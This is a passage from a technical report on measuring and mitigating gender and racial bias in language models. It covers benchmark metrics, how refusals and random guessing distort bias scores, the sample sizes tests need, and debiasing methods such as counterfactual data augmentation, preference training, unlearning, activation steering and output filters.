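gap in wrong acceptances = share of unqualified women who get "yes" − share of unqualified men who get "yes"

Both are 10 percentage points here. With matched prompts, counting the pairs whose answers differ also helps, since an average can hide these differences.

### Scores on the stereotype tests

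StereoSet has three scores, which Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thinking Fair and Slow*. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items for which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite (ideally 50). The language modelling score, LM, is the percentage for which the unrelated option is the least probable, and 100 is ideal. A third score, ICAT, combines them. The published results fit the formula

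ICAT = LM × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model that ranks the options at random has a perfect SS of 50 but an LM of about 33, so its ICAT is also about 33. Mistral-7B had an SS of 63.7, an LM of 89.9 and an ICAT of 65.3. When Furniturewala and colleagues added an opening sentence saying that the text was unbiased, LM rose to 91.2, but SS moved further from 50, to 65.4, and ICAT fell to 63.1. The same sentence raised SS in the other three models they tested.

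ICAT also falls when a correction goes too far. If LM is taken as the share of answers that weren't unrelated, the choices that Llama-3.1-8B made in Xia's experiment have an ICAT of 73 with the stereotyped context, 37 without it and 90 with the Static correction at γ = 0.5.

The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model favours the stereotyped sentence, and the ideal score is 50. It does not measure whether the model can tell sensible sentences from nonsense, so a model that ranks the sentences at random also scores about 50.

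BBQ has separate scores for questions with and without enough information. "Biased" answers are those that fit the stereotype, whether the question asks who is bad at maths or who is good at it. For questions with enough information,

bias score = 2 × (biased answers) / (answers other than "unknown") − 1

For questions without enough information, the same expression is multiplied by the error rate:

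bias score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (biased answers) / (answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Both run from −1 to 1, often written as −100 to 100, and positive values mean that the answers lean toward stereotypes. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of BBQ to India, has a formula for the second case that looks different:

bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / (all questions without enough information)

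The two versions are equivalent because every answer other than "unknown" is an error on these questions. The simpler version makes it easier to see that a low score can mean either few errors or errors that balance out.

### Low scores from refusals and guesses

Here are four invented models that each answer 100 BBQ questions without enough information and 100 with it:

| Model | Without: "unknown" | Without: stereotyped | Without: anti-stereotyped | Without: bias score | With: accuracy |
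|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Always "unknown" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 33% |
| Competent | 96 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 95% |

The last three have the same bias score, but only one of them is useful. Parrish and colleagues themselves warn that a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is fair.

On questions with enough information, a model that always answers "unknown" has no valid bias score, because the formula divides by zero. *MASCRDM* (2026) avoids this by replacing a zero in the denominator with 1. The model then scores −100, the strongest possible lean against stereotypes, even though it never picked anyone. BharatBBQ treats wrong "unknown" answers as failures to answer the question and counts them only in the accuracy.

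In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) use the term "vacuous neutrality" for models that look unbiased only because they guess, abstain or keep choosing the same option. They tested nine small open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on BBQ, and nearly all bias scores were within 15 points of zero. The Qwen2.5 models had the scores closest to zero, but their F1 score on questions without enough information was only about 16%. A model that always answered with the same letter would get about 17%, if F1 is averaged over three equally common letters. Consistent with this, they found that Qwen2.5-3B's answers were heavily concentrated on one option. Such a habit produces almost no measured bias because the stereotyped answer appears under each letter about equally often.

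A model with low bias can also be competent. Phi-3.5-Mini scored over 90% on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, and Phi-4-Mini scored over 95% on questions that did. Further training on the task improved models' answers when there was enough information but made them worse at recognising when there wasn't.

Refusals can hide bias in decisions too. Suppose a model is asked whether to interview each applicant, and it answers "yes" for 60 of 100 men and "no" for 40. For 100 women with the same records, it answers "yes" for 45, "no" for 30 and refuses 25 times. A tester who discards the refusals finds that 60% of each group gets an interview. A tester who counts all the applicants finds a gap of 15 points. Testers should therefore report the refusal rate for each group and how they treated refusals.

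### How many cases a test needs

A small test can miss a gap that matters. Suppose a model invites 50% of men and 45% of women. The usual standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two independent groups with rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

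where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. In this example,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

so the test needs about 3,120 applications in all. If the gap were half as large, with rates of 50% and 47.5%, it would need about four times as many.

Matched pairs usually need fewer. In independent groups, much of the variation comes from differences between the applicants, such as their experience. In a matched pair, both versions have the same experience, so it affects both answers alike. Only pairs with two different answers carry information about the gap. If d is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs is about

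n = 7.84 × (d − gap²) / gap²

Suppose only the man gets "yes" in 7.5% of pairs and only the woman in 2.5%. The gap is again 5 points and d is 0.10, so n is 7.84 × 0.0975 / 0.0025, or about 306 pairs. That is 612 prompts instead of 3,120. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated, d would be 0.50 and the formula would again give 1,560 pairs. In practice the answers are closely related. In Havinga's tests, changing a man to a woman changed the top answer in at most 3.5% of pairs.

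The pairs must also be independent of one another. Thirty applications with ten pairs of names each give 300 pairs, but these contain much less information than 300 pairs from different applications, because a model that responds oddly to one application may do so with every name.

Even if the 306 pairs show no gap after the correction, there could still be one. If 10% of pairs still give different answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 3.5 points. To test whether the correction worked, the tester should compute the change in the gap on the same pairs and give a confidence interval for that change. A gap that was statistically significant before the correction and not afterwards isn't enough to show that it worked.

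Published benchmarks have the same problem. On all 1,508 pairs of CrowS-Pairs, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. In a category with 60 pairs, the margin is about 13 points, which is larger than most improvements that papers report.

### Running a method in reverse

A method may reduce bias for reasons that have nothing to do with its explanation. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, proposed three checks for methods that rely on a description of the unwanted behaviour:

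- **Reverse the description.** If describing rude language makes a method reduce rudeness, describing polite language should make it increase rudeness.
- **Replace the description with nonsense or a blank.** The method should then work less well.
- **Repeat both checks on ordinary prompts.** The method should pass them there as well as on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

They applied these checks to Self-Debias, using GPT-2 Large, a decay constant κ of 100 and about 1,200 provocative prompts. They also tested a plain instruction, which they call Instructive Debiasing, on a version of GPT-3. It begins "Be positive, polite, respectful" and its reverse asks for the opposite. The table gives the average rate of six unwanted attributes, such as threats and profanity:

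| Description | Self-Debias, GPT-2 Large | Plain instruction, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.2% | 11.9% |
| Original | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| Reversed | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Nonsense | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Blank | 19.0% | 10.5% |

Self-Debias failed the first check. Telling the model that the text was polite and respectful, and then penalising the words this made more likely, should have produced ruder text. Instead, it achieved about three quarters of the reduction seen with the original descriptions. Replacing the description with random letters achieved half of that reduction. Morabito and colleagues count the second check as passed because the original descriptions worked best, but much of the effect apparently comes from changing the probabilities at all, regardless of the description.

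The failure may be due to the model rather than the method. The plain instruction passed on GPT-3 but failed the reversal on GPT-2, which seems to have distinguished poorly between polite and rude descriptions. Morabito and colleagues couldn't run Self-Debias on GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't give access to the model's full probabilities.

They list the third check for Self-Debias as passed in one place and failed in another. It failed by their own definition, because the reversed descriptions also reduced toxicity on ordinary prompts. But this result means little, since the average rate on those prompts was 0.25% before any correction, or about three continuations in 1,200.

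A method that uses a neutral prompt has no description to reverse. Setting γ to −0.5 instead should make the gap in log-odds between prompts about a man and a woman 1.5 times as large. If both prompts have the same neutral version, this result follows from the formula, so the test only checks that the code is correct. A more informative test is to mask unrelated words, such as the day of the week, and leave the gender in place. The gap should then stay about the same. If it shrinks nearly as much as with the real neutral prompt, the improvement comes from masking in general or from a limit on the choice of tokens.

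### Doubts about the benchmarks

The stereotype tests have been heavily criticized. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four of them, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that they often don't make clear what they measure and rely on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is and why it is harmful. In the StereoSet item about girls being "soft" or "determined", for example, the two words aren't opposites, and it isn't obvious that a model does harm by assigning one of them a slightly higher probability.

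Many of the items are also faulty. Nangia and colleagues, who made CrowS-Pairs and so weren't disinterested, had crowdworkers check samples from both datasets. The workers confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet ones. Faulty items can make a model look less biased. Suppose 38% of the items are faulty, and a model prefers the stereotype in 60% of the valid items and chooses at random in the rest. Its score is 0.62 × 60 + 0.38 × 50, or about 56. That is about 6 points above the unbiased score of 50 instead of 10, so the score understates the bias by more than a third.

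Later work has tried to address these problems. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned up both datasets using the guidelines of Blodgett and colleagues. BBQ uses stereotypes documented elsewhere, and its questions have right answers, so a tester can distinguish bias from incompetence. BharatBBQ covers stereotypes from India, which an American test would miss. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* uses open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, with one language model writing the questions and another judging the answers. The judge gives a high bias score only if the user didn't ask for a biased answer, the model didn't refuse, and the attribute was irrelevant to the question. This excludes many false alarms, but the result depends on the judge, which may itself be biased.

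None of these tests can show how a model will behave in a particular job, so they are best used to find problems worth investigating with matched prompts from that job.

### Realistic detail in hiring prompts

Even matched prompts can mislead if they are too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job candidates whose names signalled their race and gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was at most about 2 percentage points.

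Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only "yes" or "no". Across all the experiments, the average gaps reached 12 points, and 15 with particular combinations of model, company details and instruction.

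All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the gender gaps favoured women. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed phrases like "people from all backgrounds", which appears on Meta's page, so such phrases don't seem to explain the direction. Here too, Fair-CCD's fixed assumption about which group is disadvantaged could widen a gap.

The effects of small changes to the prompt were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. A model that rejects everyone has no gap, which is the same problem as with refusals.

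Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names on the résumés with a proxy for race, membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to indicate Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate white ones. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another that used General Motors' details and the top-10% rule. They acknowledge that a college also indicates prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole difference.

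The models' explanations did not reveal any of this. For 63 résumés, changing the race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but none of its explanations mentioned either. Testing for bias therefore requires comparing decisions, not just reading the explanations.

These prompts were still simpler than real ones, since most had no detailed job description. The lesson is to test a correction in the exact prompt the software will use, and to repeat the test whenever that prompt changes.

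### Bias in current frontier models

The commercial models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026, describes two tests of bias. One is BBQ, for which it reports accuracy and bias scores on both kinds of question. BBQ has been public since 2021, so a new model may have seen its questions during training, and a good score is weaker evidence of low bias than it was for older models.

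The other test covers political bias, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposing viewpoints. Another Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The improvement came mainly from requests for humorous stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user. It didn't come from declining to answer, since the refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. But the judge may miss some of the same biases because it belongs to the same family of models, and even-handedness on politics doesn't show that a model treats men and women evenly in hiring.

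Neither test measures how well a correction during decoding would work on such a model. To find out, someone with access to its token probabilities would have to run the five steps on it.

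## Changing the model: fine-tuning and activation steering

The methods described so far leave the model's weights unchanged and correct each answer as the model writes it. Fairness training changes the weights beforehand, so the model again needs to run only once per token. The three common kinds of fairness training are based on different assumptions about where the bias comes from.

### Training on swapped text

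Counterfactual data augmentation assumes that the bias comes from an imbalance in the training text. A program copies a sentence such as "The engineer checked his drawings", replacing "his" with "her", and the model then trains further on both versions.

This would work perfectly in the invented corpus of technical and domestic texts. Once every text has a swapped copy, men and women are equally common in both kinds of text. The model then learns a probability of 0.175 for "engineer" for either gender, the same as back-door adjustment gives. In the variant where gender has an effect of its own, the swapped corpus gives 0.258 for either gender, the same as the neutral prompt, so augmentation also erases an effect that someone may have wanted to keep. It can create false sentences too, for example about a man's pregnancy.

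Swapping words often makes a model worse at ordinary language, since the new sentences differ from natural text. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to prevent this with a method called Context-CDA. A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context. The program then discards the 30% of sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the model in training. They trained five small models on news commentary, with these results on StereoSet's gender items for two of them:

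| Training | BERT: stereotype score | BERT: language score | GPT-2: stereotype score | GPT-2: language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Swapped text | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

The added context preserved most of the language ability that plain swapping had removed. The stereotype score moved about halfway to the ideal of 50 for GPT-2, but less than a quarter of the way for BERT. The method covers only men and women.

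Larger models can also lose knowledge. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with plain augmentation on questions about common misconceptions. Llama-2-7B's truthfulness score, rated by another model, fell from 80.4 to 75.5 after training with swapped gender terms and to 39.5 with swapped race terms. However, the race-trained model's answers overlapped more with the human reference answers than before, so it got worse on one measure and better on the other. For Phi-2, a smaller Microsoft model, augmentation lowered the truthfulness score from 43.0 to between 33.4 and 37.5, while Self-Debias left it at 42.8.

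### Training on preferred answers

Preference training assumes that the model can already give a fair answer but ranks a biased one above it. Each training example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For the prompt "The physicist was getting ready to go to work.", *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "She is a young woman with perfect vision" as the better answer and "He is an older white male with glasses" as the worse one. This example also shows a weakness of such data, because nothing is wrong with a physicist being an older man, and a model that learned this preference too strongly would describe every physicist as a young woman.

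Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, trained on reasoning instead of single sentences. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one line of reasoning based only on the facts and another that relied on a shortcut, such as assuming that doctors are male. This produced 15,388 examples, some with questions from BBQ. The training measures how far the good reasoning is ahead:

lead = score of the good reasoning − score of the biased reasoning

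where a score is a multiple of the average log-probability per token. It then minimises

loss = −w × log(1 / (1 + exp(−lead))) + (1 − w) × max(0, δ − lead)²

The first term resembles ordinary preference training, and its effect fades once the good reasoning scores higher than the shortcut. The second term still has an effect until the difference reaches the margin δ. Feng and colleagues added it because a model that scores the good reasoning barely higher may return to the shortcut on a slightly different question.

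After this training, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat answered 97.5% of BBQ questions without enough information correctly, compared with 50.4% after ordinary preference training. The paper's results for a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, include the untrained version and are less encouraging:

| Training | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias | StereoSet accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
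| None | 56.4% | 4.8 | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Preference training | 57.6% | 9.1 | 47.1% | 71.3% |
| Preference training with C2PO | 65.5% | 6.5 | 46.7% | 76.2% |

Bias here means differences in error rates between groups, not BBQ's own score. C2PO reduced the bias that preference training had added, but the model, like all eight trained versions in this comparison, was still more biased than the untrained one. It got better at maths and at the kinds of questions it was trained on, but its accuracy on StereoSet, which was not in the training data, fell by 13 percentage points.

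### Unlearning stereotypes

Unlearning assumes that the weights store stereotypes in a form that training can weaken without damaging much else. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* describes a method, BiasUnlearn, that combines three goals:

- **Forget:** make a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling girls "soft", less probable than it was in the original model.
- **Retain:** make the matching sentence without the stereotype, here with "determined", more probable.
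- **Stay close:** keep the predictions for unrelated text near those of the original model.

The training mixes a few of the opposite sentences into the set to forget, which slows any reversal of the bias. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias drops below 50 anyway, the two sets swap roles. Without the retain goal, GPT-2 Large's language score was 57.7 after 1,000 training steps, compared with 93.0 for the full method.

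The experiments also included two methods that work during decoding, Self-Debias and Counterfactually Aware Fair Inference, which evens out predictions across groups. These are the StereoSet results for Llama3-8B:

| Method | Stereotype score | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | – |
| Training on anti-stereotyped text | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| Counterfactually Aware Fair Inference | 64.4 | −5.1 |
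| BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 |

BiasUnlearn has a clear advantage here because its training and test items come from two parts of the same dataset. The paper tests on StereoSet's development set, and also says that scores on "the development set" determine when the training sets swap roles. If these are the same items, test scores partly guided the training. CrowS-Pairs is a more independent check. On its religion items, Llama3-8B's score fell from 74.3 to 52.4, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

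The weight changes learned on Llama3-8B also worked when added to its instruction-tuned version, lowering that version's stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8 and its language score from 91.1 to 89.8. This supports the idea that the bias comes from the initial training and survives later training. But later training can also introduce new bias, so the paper's inference that future models built on an unbiased base would be essentially unbiased doesn't follow.

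### Prompting and training in BiasFreeBench

Papers on debiasing often use different tests and compare against different methods, so Xu and colleagues compared four prompting methods and four training methods on the same questions. They used seven models, but report only prompting results for GPT-4o mini, the one commercial model. Most of the training used StereoSet pairs like the one about the physicist.

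One of the training methods, called Task Vector, is the counterpart of a bias-eliciting prompt. It trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

corrected weights = original weights − (biased weights − original weights)

The main measure, the Bias-Free Score, is the percentage of answers that don't follow the stereotype. The table shows some of the results on BBQ questions without enough information:

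| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 46.7 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 |
| Training on fairer answers only | 52.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 |
| Preference training | 58.6 | 85.9 | 43.4 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 90.0 | 64.6 |
| General safety training | 46.1 | 47.3 | 38.8 |

On average, prompting beat training on all six models that received both. It also beat training on FairMT-Bench, a test with five-turn conversations. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step raised its score on that test from 76.8 to 94.4, while preference training raised it to 82.5.

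Task Vector did best among the training methods on BBQ but made the models worse at other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on a reading test and by 34 on a test of cause and effect. Preference training changed accuracy on these tests by at most two points in any model.

The Bias-Free Score counts both "unknown" and the anti-stereotyped person as good answers, and its BBQ part leaves out questions that give enough information to answer. A model would therefore score 100 if it always answered "unknown" or always picked the anti-stereotyped person. Prompts that ask a model to avoid bias probably make it decline more often, which helps on this test but could hurt on questions with a definite answer.

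Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, measured this drawback. An anti-bias opening raised Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on BBQ questions without enough information from 59% to 83%, but lowered it on questions with enough information from 85% to 69%. BiasFreeBench is still good evidence for trying a prompt before training the model, but it has no results for correcting probabilities during decoding.

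### COFT compared with trained models

Fayyazi and colleagues made that comparison in the appendix of their paper on COFT. One of their trained baselines used counterfactual data augmentation. The other used adversarial training, which penalises a model when its output reveals the sensitive words. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B, where lower is better:

| Method | BBQ, biased answers | StereoSet bias | Utrecht, hiring gap | COMPAS, gap |
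|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.184 | 0.161 |
| Data augmentation | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.133 |
| COFT | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

The order was the same on all six models, and COFT's rate of biased answers on BBQ was 0.04 to 0.06 lower than adversarial training's.

But the trained models had little chance to do better, so the comparison shows only that COFT beats light training, which may not be the best available. Fayyazi and colleagues ran augmentation for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, with settings from earlier work, and ran adversarial training on a similar schedule. They chose COFT's settings on validation data. In Parihar and colleagues' experiments, which used different models and data, bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 epochs.

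In the BiasUnlearn experiments, by contrast, training did much better than two decoding methods. In both papers, the new method did best, and the competing methods mostly ran with settings taken from elsewhere. A fair test would put the same effort into tuning each method and use a dataset that neither had been trained or tuned on.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that represent the text so far at each layer, without changing its weights. A program can find a direction for gender by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and averaging the differences between their activations. During use, it adds or subtracts a multiple of this direction at a chosen layer. This resembles the comparison with a neutral prompt, but the program measures the difference in advance and applies it inside the model, so it needs no second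 run. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) chooses the multiple by testing a range of values, because stronger steering reduces accuracy.

Xia corrects logits instead of hidden layers, and published examples show why someone might avoid changing the latter. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a steered model completed "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The paper counts this as a successful change of output, but it is nonsense and still compares women unfavourably with men. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) sorts 47 outputs from a steered 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by type of failure. Four were unstable because the steering was too strong, two were repetitive, and five kept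 some of the bias. For example, "Boys are careless" became a statement that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility, which treats genders equally but is unhelpful.

Other steering methods reduce bias without breaking the model. *FairSteer* (2025) uses a classifier to detect bias in the activations and steers only when it finds some. In Feng and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, FairSteer reduced bias on BBQ from 4.8 to 3.5, but also reduced accuracy from 56.4% to 48.7%. Accuracy in maths hardly changed.

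Lin and colleagues changed individual neurons, which are single numbers in the list of activations. Their method finds the neurons that contribute most to biased predictions and sets them to a constant C just before the model computes its logits. These are the results for Llama3.1-8B with one of their two ways of finding the neurons:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender: stereotype score | 77.3 | 69.8 |
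| StereoSet, gender: language score | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| BBQ accuracy without enough information | 54.5% | 74.5% |
| BBQ accuracy with enough information | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| WinoBias, gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices | 25.3 points | 1.0 point |

The location may help explain why this worked. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the neurons, so the intervention changes the logit of a token v by

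[sum of (C − neuron's value) × neuron's weight for v over the chosen neurons]

It therefore also corrects the logits, but without a comparison prompt. A change in an earlier layer passes through many later computations, which can weaken it or make it affect unrelated words.

The choice of model matters too. Lin and colleagues also tested an older method that suppresses neurons throughout the network. On StereoSet's gender items, it had no effect on Llama3.1-8B's scores, but it lowered Llama3.2-3B's language score from 97.7 to 66.4. Llama3.2-3B's stereotype score also fell, from 82.4 to 44.7, which would look like progress without the language score. Whether steering works or damages the model probably depends on the layer, the strength, the model and whether the program steers every input, but no experiment here varies all of these separately.

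Steering can also lower a bias score by making a model answer less often, a problem that *Beyond Bias Scores: Answerability Confounds in Activation Steering* (2026) examines. Suppose a model is given 100 BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer. It picks the stereotyped person in 30 and the other person in 10, for a bias score of 0.20. If steering makes it decline a random half of the 40 questions it had answered, those counts become 15 and 5, and the score falls to 0.10 even though the model still picks the stereotyped person three times as often as the other.

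### Choosing an approach

| | Fairness training | Activation steering | Comparison with a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per answer | None | Very small, plus any classifier | A second run for every token |
| Up-front cost | Training data, computation and new tests | Paired prompts, and a search for the layer and strength | A word list or detector, and a choice of γ |
| Access needed | Weights | Activations | Probabilities of all tokens |
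| Biases nobody listed | Sometimes reduced | Reduced only if they share the chosen direction | Unaffected, unless the removed words cause them |
| Undoing it | Restore the old weights | Switch it off | Switch it off, or change γ for one request |
| New topics | Depends on the training data | The direction may no longer fit | Works where the program finds the right words and the task doesn't need them |

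Training can reduce bias that comparison with a neutral prompt can't, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman when the prompt gives no gender. It can also reduce types of bias that the training data doesn't cover. In BiasFreeBench, preference training on gender examples alone worked about as well across BBQ's nine categories as training on all types of bias. This doesn't happen reliably, since almost all the fine-tuning and preference training in that experiment made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse.

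The total computation depends on how many answers the model will write. BiasUnlearn needs only a few hundred training steps and adds almost no computation per answer, so it suits a service with many users and one stable definition of fairness. It trains a small set of additional weights, which the operator can store separately and remove. A neutral prompt suits a tool that handles both care summaries and medical questions better, because the program can switch the correction off when a patient's sex matters, whereas a trained model has to learn from examples when it does.

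### Combining training and decoding correction

Nothing in the procedure prevents someone from training a model first and then comparing prompts. If both versions of a matched pair have the same neutral prompt, the effects on the gap in log-odds multiply:

remaining gap = (1 − γ) × gap after training

Suppose the original gap is 1.0 and training reduces it to 0.5. With γ at 0.6, the remaining gap is 0.2, compared with 0.4 without training. Alternatively, γ could be lowered to 0.2, which would leave the same 0.4 gap as using 0.6 without training. The milder correction would preserve more of the attribute's useful influence, unless training had already removed it. γ and any token cutoffs need tuning again after training because the model's probabilities have changed.

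The combination is less straightforward with a bias-eliciting prompt. A model that has unlearned a stereotype may no longer produce it when prompted, which would leave little to subtract. Fair-CCD's correction always favours the same group, so it could create a gap in the opposite direction if training had already closed the original one.

There is little evidence on how well decoding corrections work when combined with fine-tuning. Schick and colleagues found that Self-Debias and further training on non-toxic text worked better together than separately, but they measured toxic language on GPT2-XL. Fayyazi and colleagues found that COFT worked about as well on instruction-tuned models as on base models. For Mistral-7B, it reduced the rate of biased answers on BBQ from 0.25 to 0.12 in the base model and from 0.24 to 0.12 in the instruction-tuned one. They didn't apply COFT to their augmented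 or adversarially trained models, which would have tested whether a decoding correction still helps after fairness training.

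## Filtering outputs and other methods that need no token probabilities

Users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it or change its activations. They can compare prompts during decoding only if the service returns the token probabilities that the comparison needs.

### Which services return token probabilities

According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the company's chat completion interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The page lists models up to GPT-6 Astra but states that support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI allowed log-probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only with reasoning switched off.

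Even then, requests could fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting probabilities for up to five tokens per position from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. A later request for 20 worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI still lets users turn off reasoning in GPT-5.6, though this alone doesn't guarantee access to the probabilities.

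Access to token probabilities can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin tried to get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The request failed, and a reply confirmed that the interface didn't yet support them. The safest check is to send a test request with the same model, interface and settings that the software will use.

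Log-probabilities for twenty tokens are enough for a one-word decision. Suppose "yes" and "no" have log-probabilities of −0.4 and −1.2 with the original prompt, and −0.9 and −0.6 with the neutral one. The log-odds of "yes" are 0.8 and −0.3 respectively, so with γ at 0.5 the corrected log-odds are 0.25. The program can compute this itself without the other tokens.

Longer text is harder because the program has to send a new request for every token, and the service has to continue a half-written answer. Some tokens will also appear in only one of the two lists. If a token has a probability of 0.08 in the original run but is missing from the 20 neutral tokens, the last of which has 0.001, its neutral probability could be anything from 0 to 0.001. OpenAI's interface lets users add a number to chosen tokens' logits, but that number stays the same for the whole answer, while the correction changes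 at every token.

A user who can't see token probabilities can estimate them for a yes/no question by asking it many times. A hundred answers give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when the true probability is 0.5. That is too imprecise to measure most of the gaps in this field.

### Filters on the finished text

A post-hoc filter works with any service because it needs only the finished text. A classifier or a second language model checks the answer, and the program then delivers it, blocks it, has a model rewrite it, or replaces it with a standard message. OpenAI's interface has such an option, which either scores the output or blocks it.

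Two error rates describe such a filter. The miss rate is the share of biased answers that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers are biased, the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 5%:

| | Biased | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Let through | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

The filter removes most of the biased answers, but three quarters of the answers it flags are acceptable, because acceptable answers are much more common than biased ones. If the program blocks every flagged answer, 490 users lose an acceptable one. Having a second model rewrite flagged answers does less harm when the flag is wrong, but that model may change facts.

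False alarms can also be a form of bias. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 acceptable answers mention gay people, and the filter flags 150 of these and 340 of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but it is 15% for answers that mention gay people and about 4% for the rest. Some older toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because the word "gay" was disproportionately common in the abusive comments in their training data. Some also rated African-American English as offensive more often than other English. A newer classifier may do better, but a single accuracy figure can't show that. A tester can check this by comparing the classifier's false-alarm rates on harmless sentences that differ only in the group mentioned or the dialect.

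Unequal treatment is a harder problem for filters. For example, a company's model might send Mario an interview invitation and Maria, who has the same record, a polite rejection. Neither letter contains a stereotype, and each would be right for some applicant. A filter that blocked Maria's letter because of its wording would also block the same letter to an unqualified man. The unfairness is in the difference between the two letters, but the filter checks only one of them. Giving the filter Maria's application doesn't solve this unless it can determine the right decision by itself.

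The program can instead run the model again on a copy of the application with the gender changed, and compare the two decisions. This takes two runs, like the comparison with a neutral prompt, but uses only the finished text. If the decisions differ, the program can refer the case to a person. That might be practical, since Havinga found such disagreements in only a few percent of pairs. With random sampling, though, two runs on the same application may also disagree, so the program should repeat each run or use the most probable answer.

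### BiasFilter

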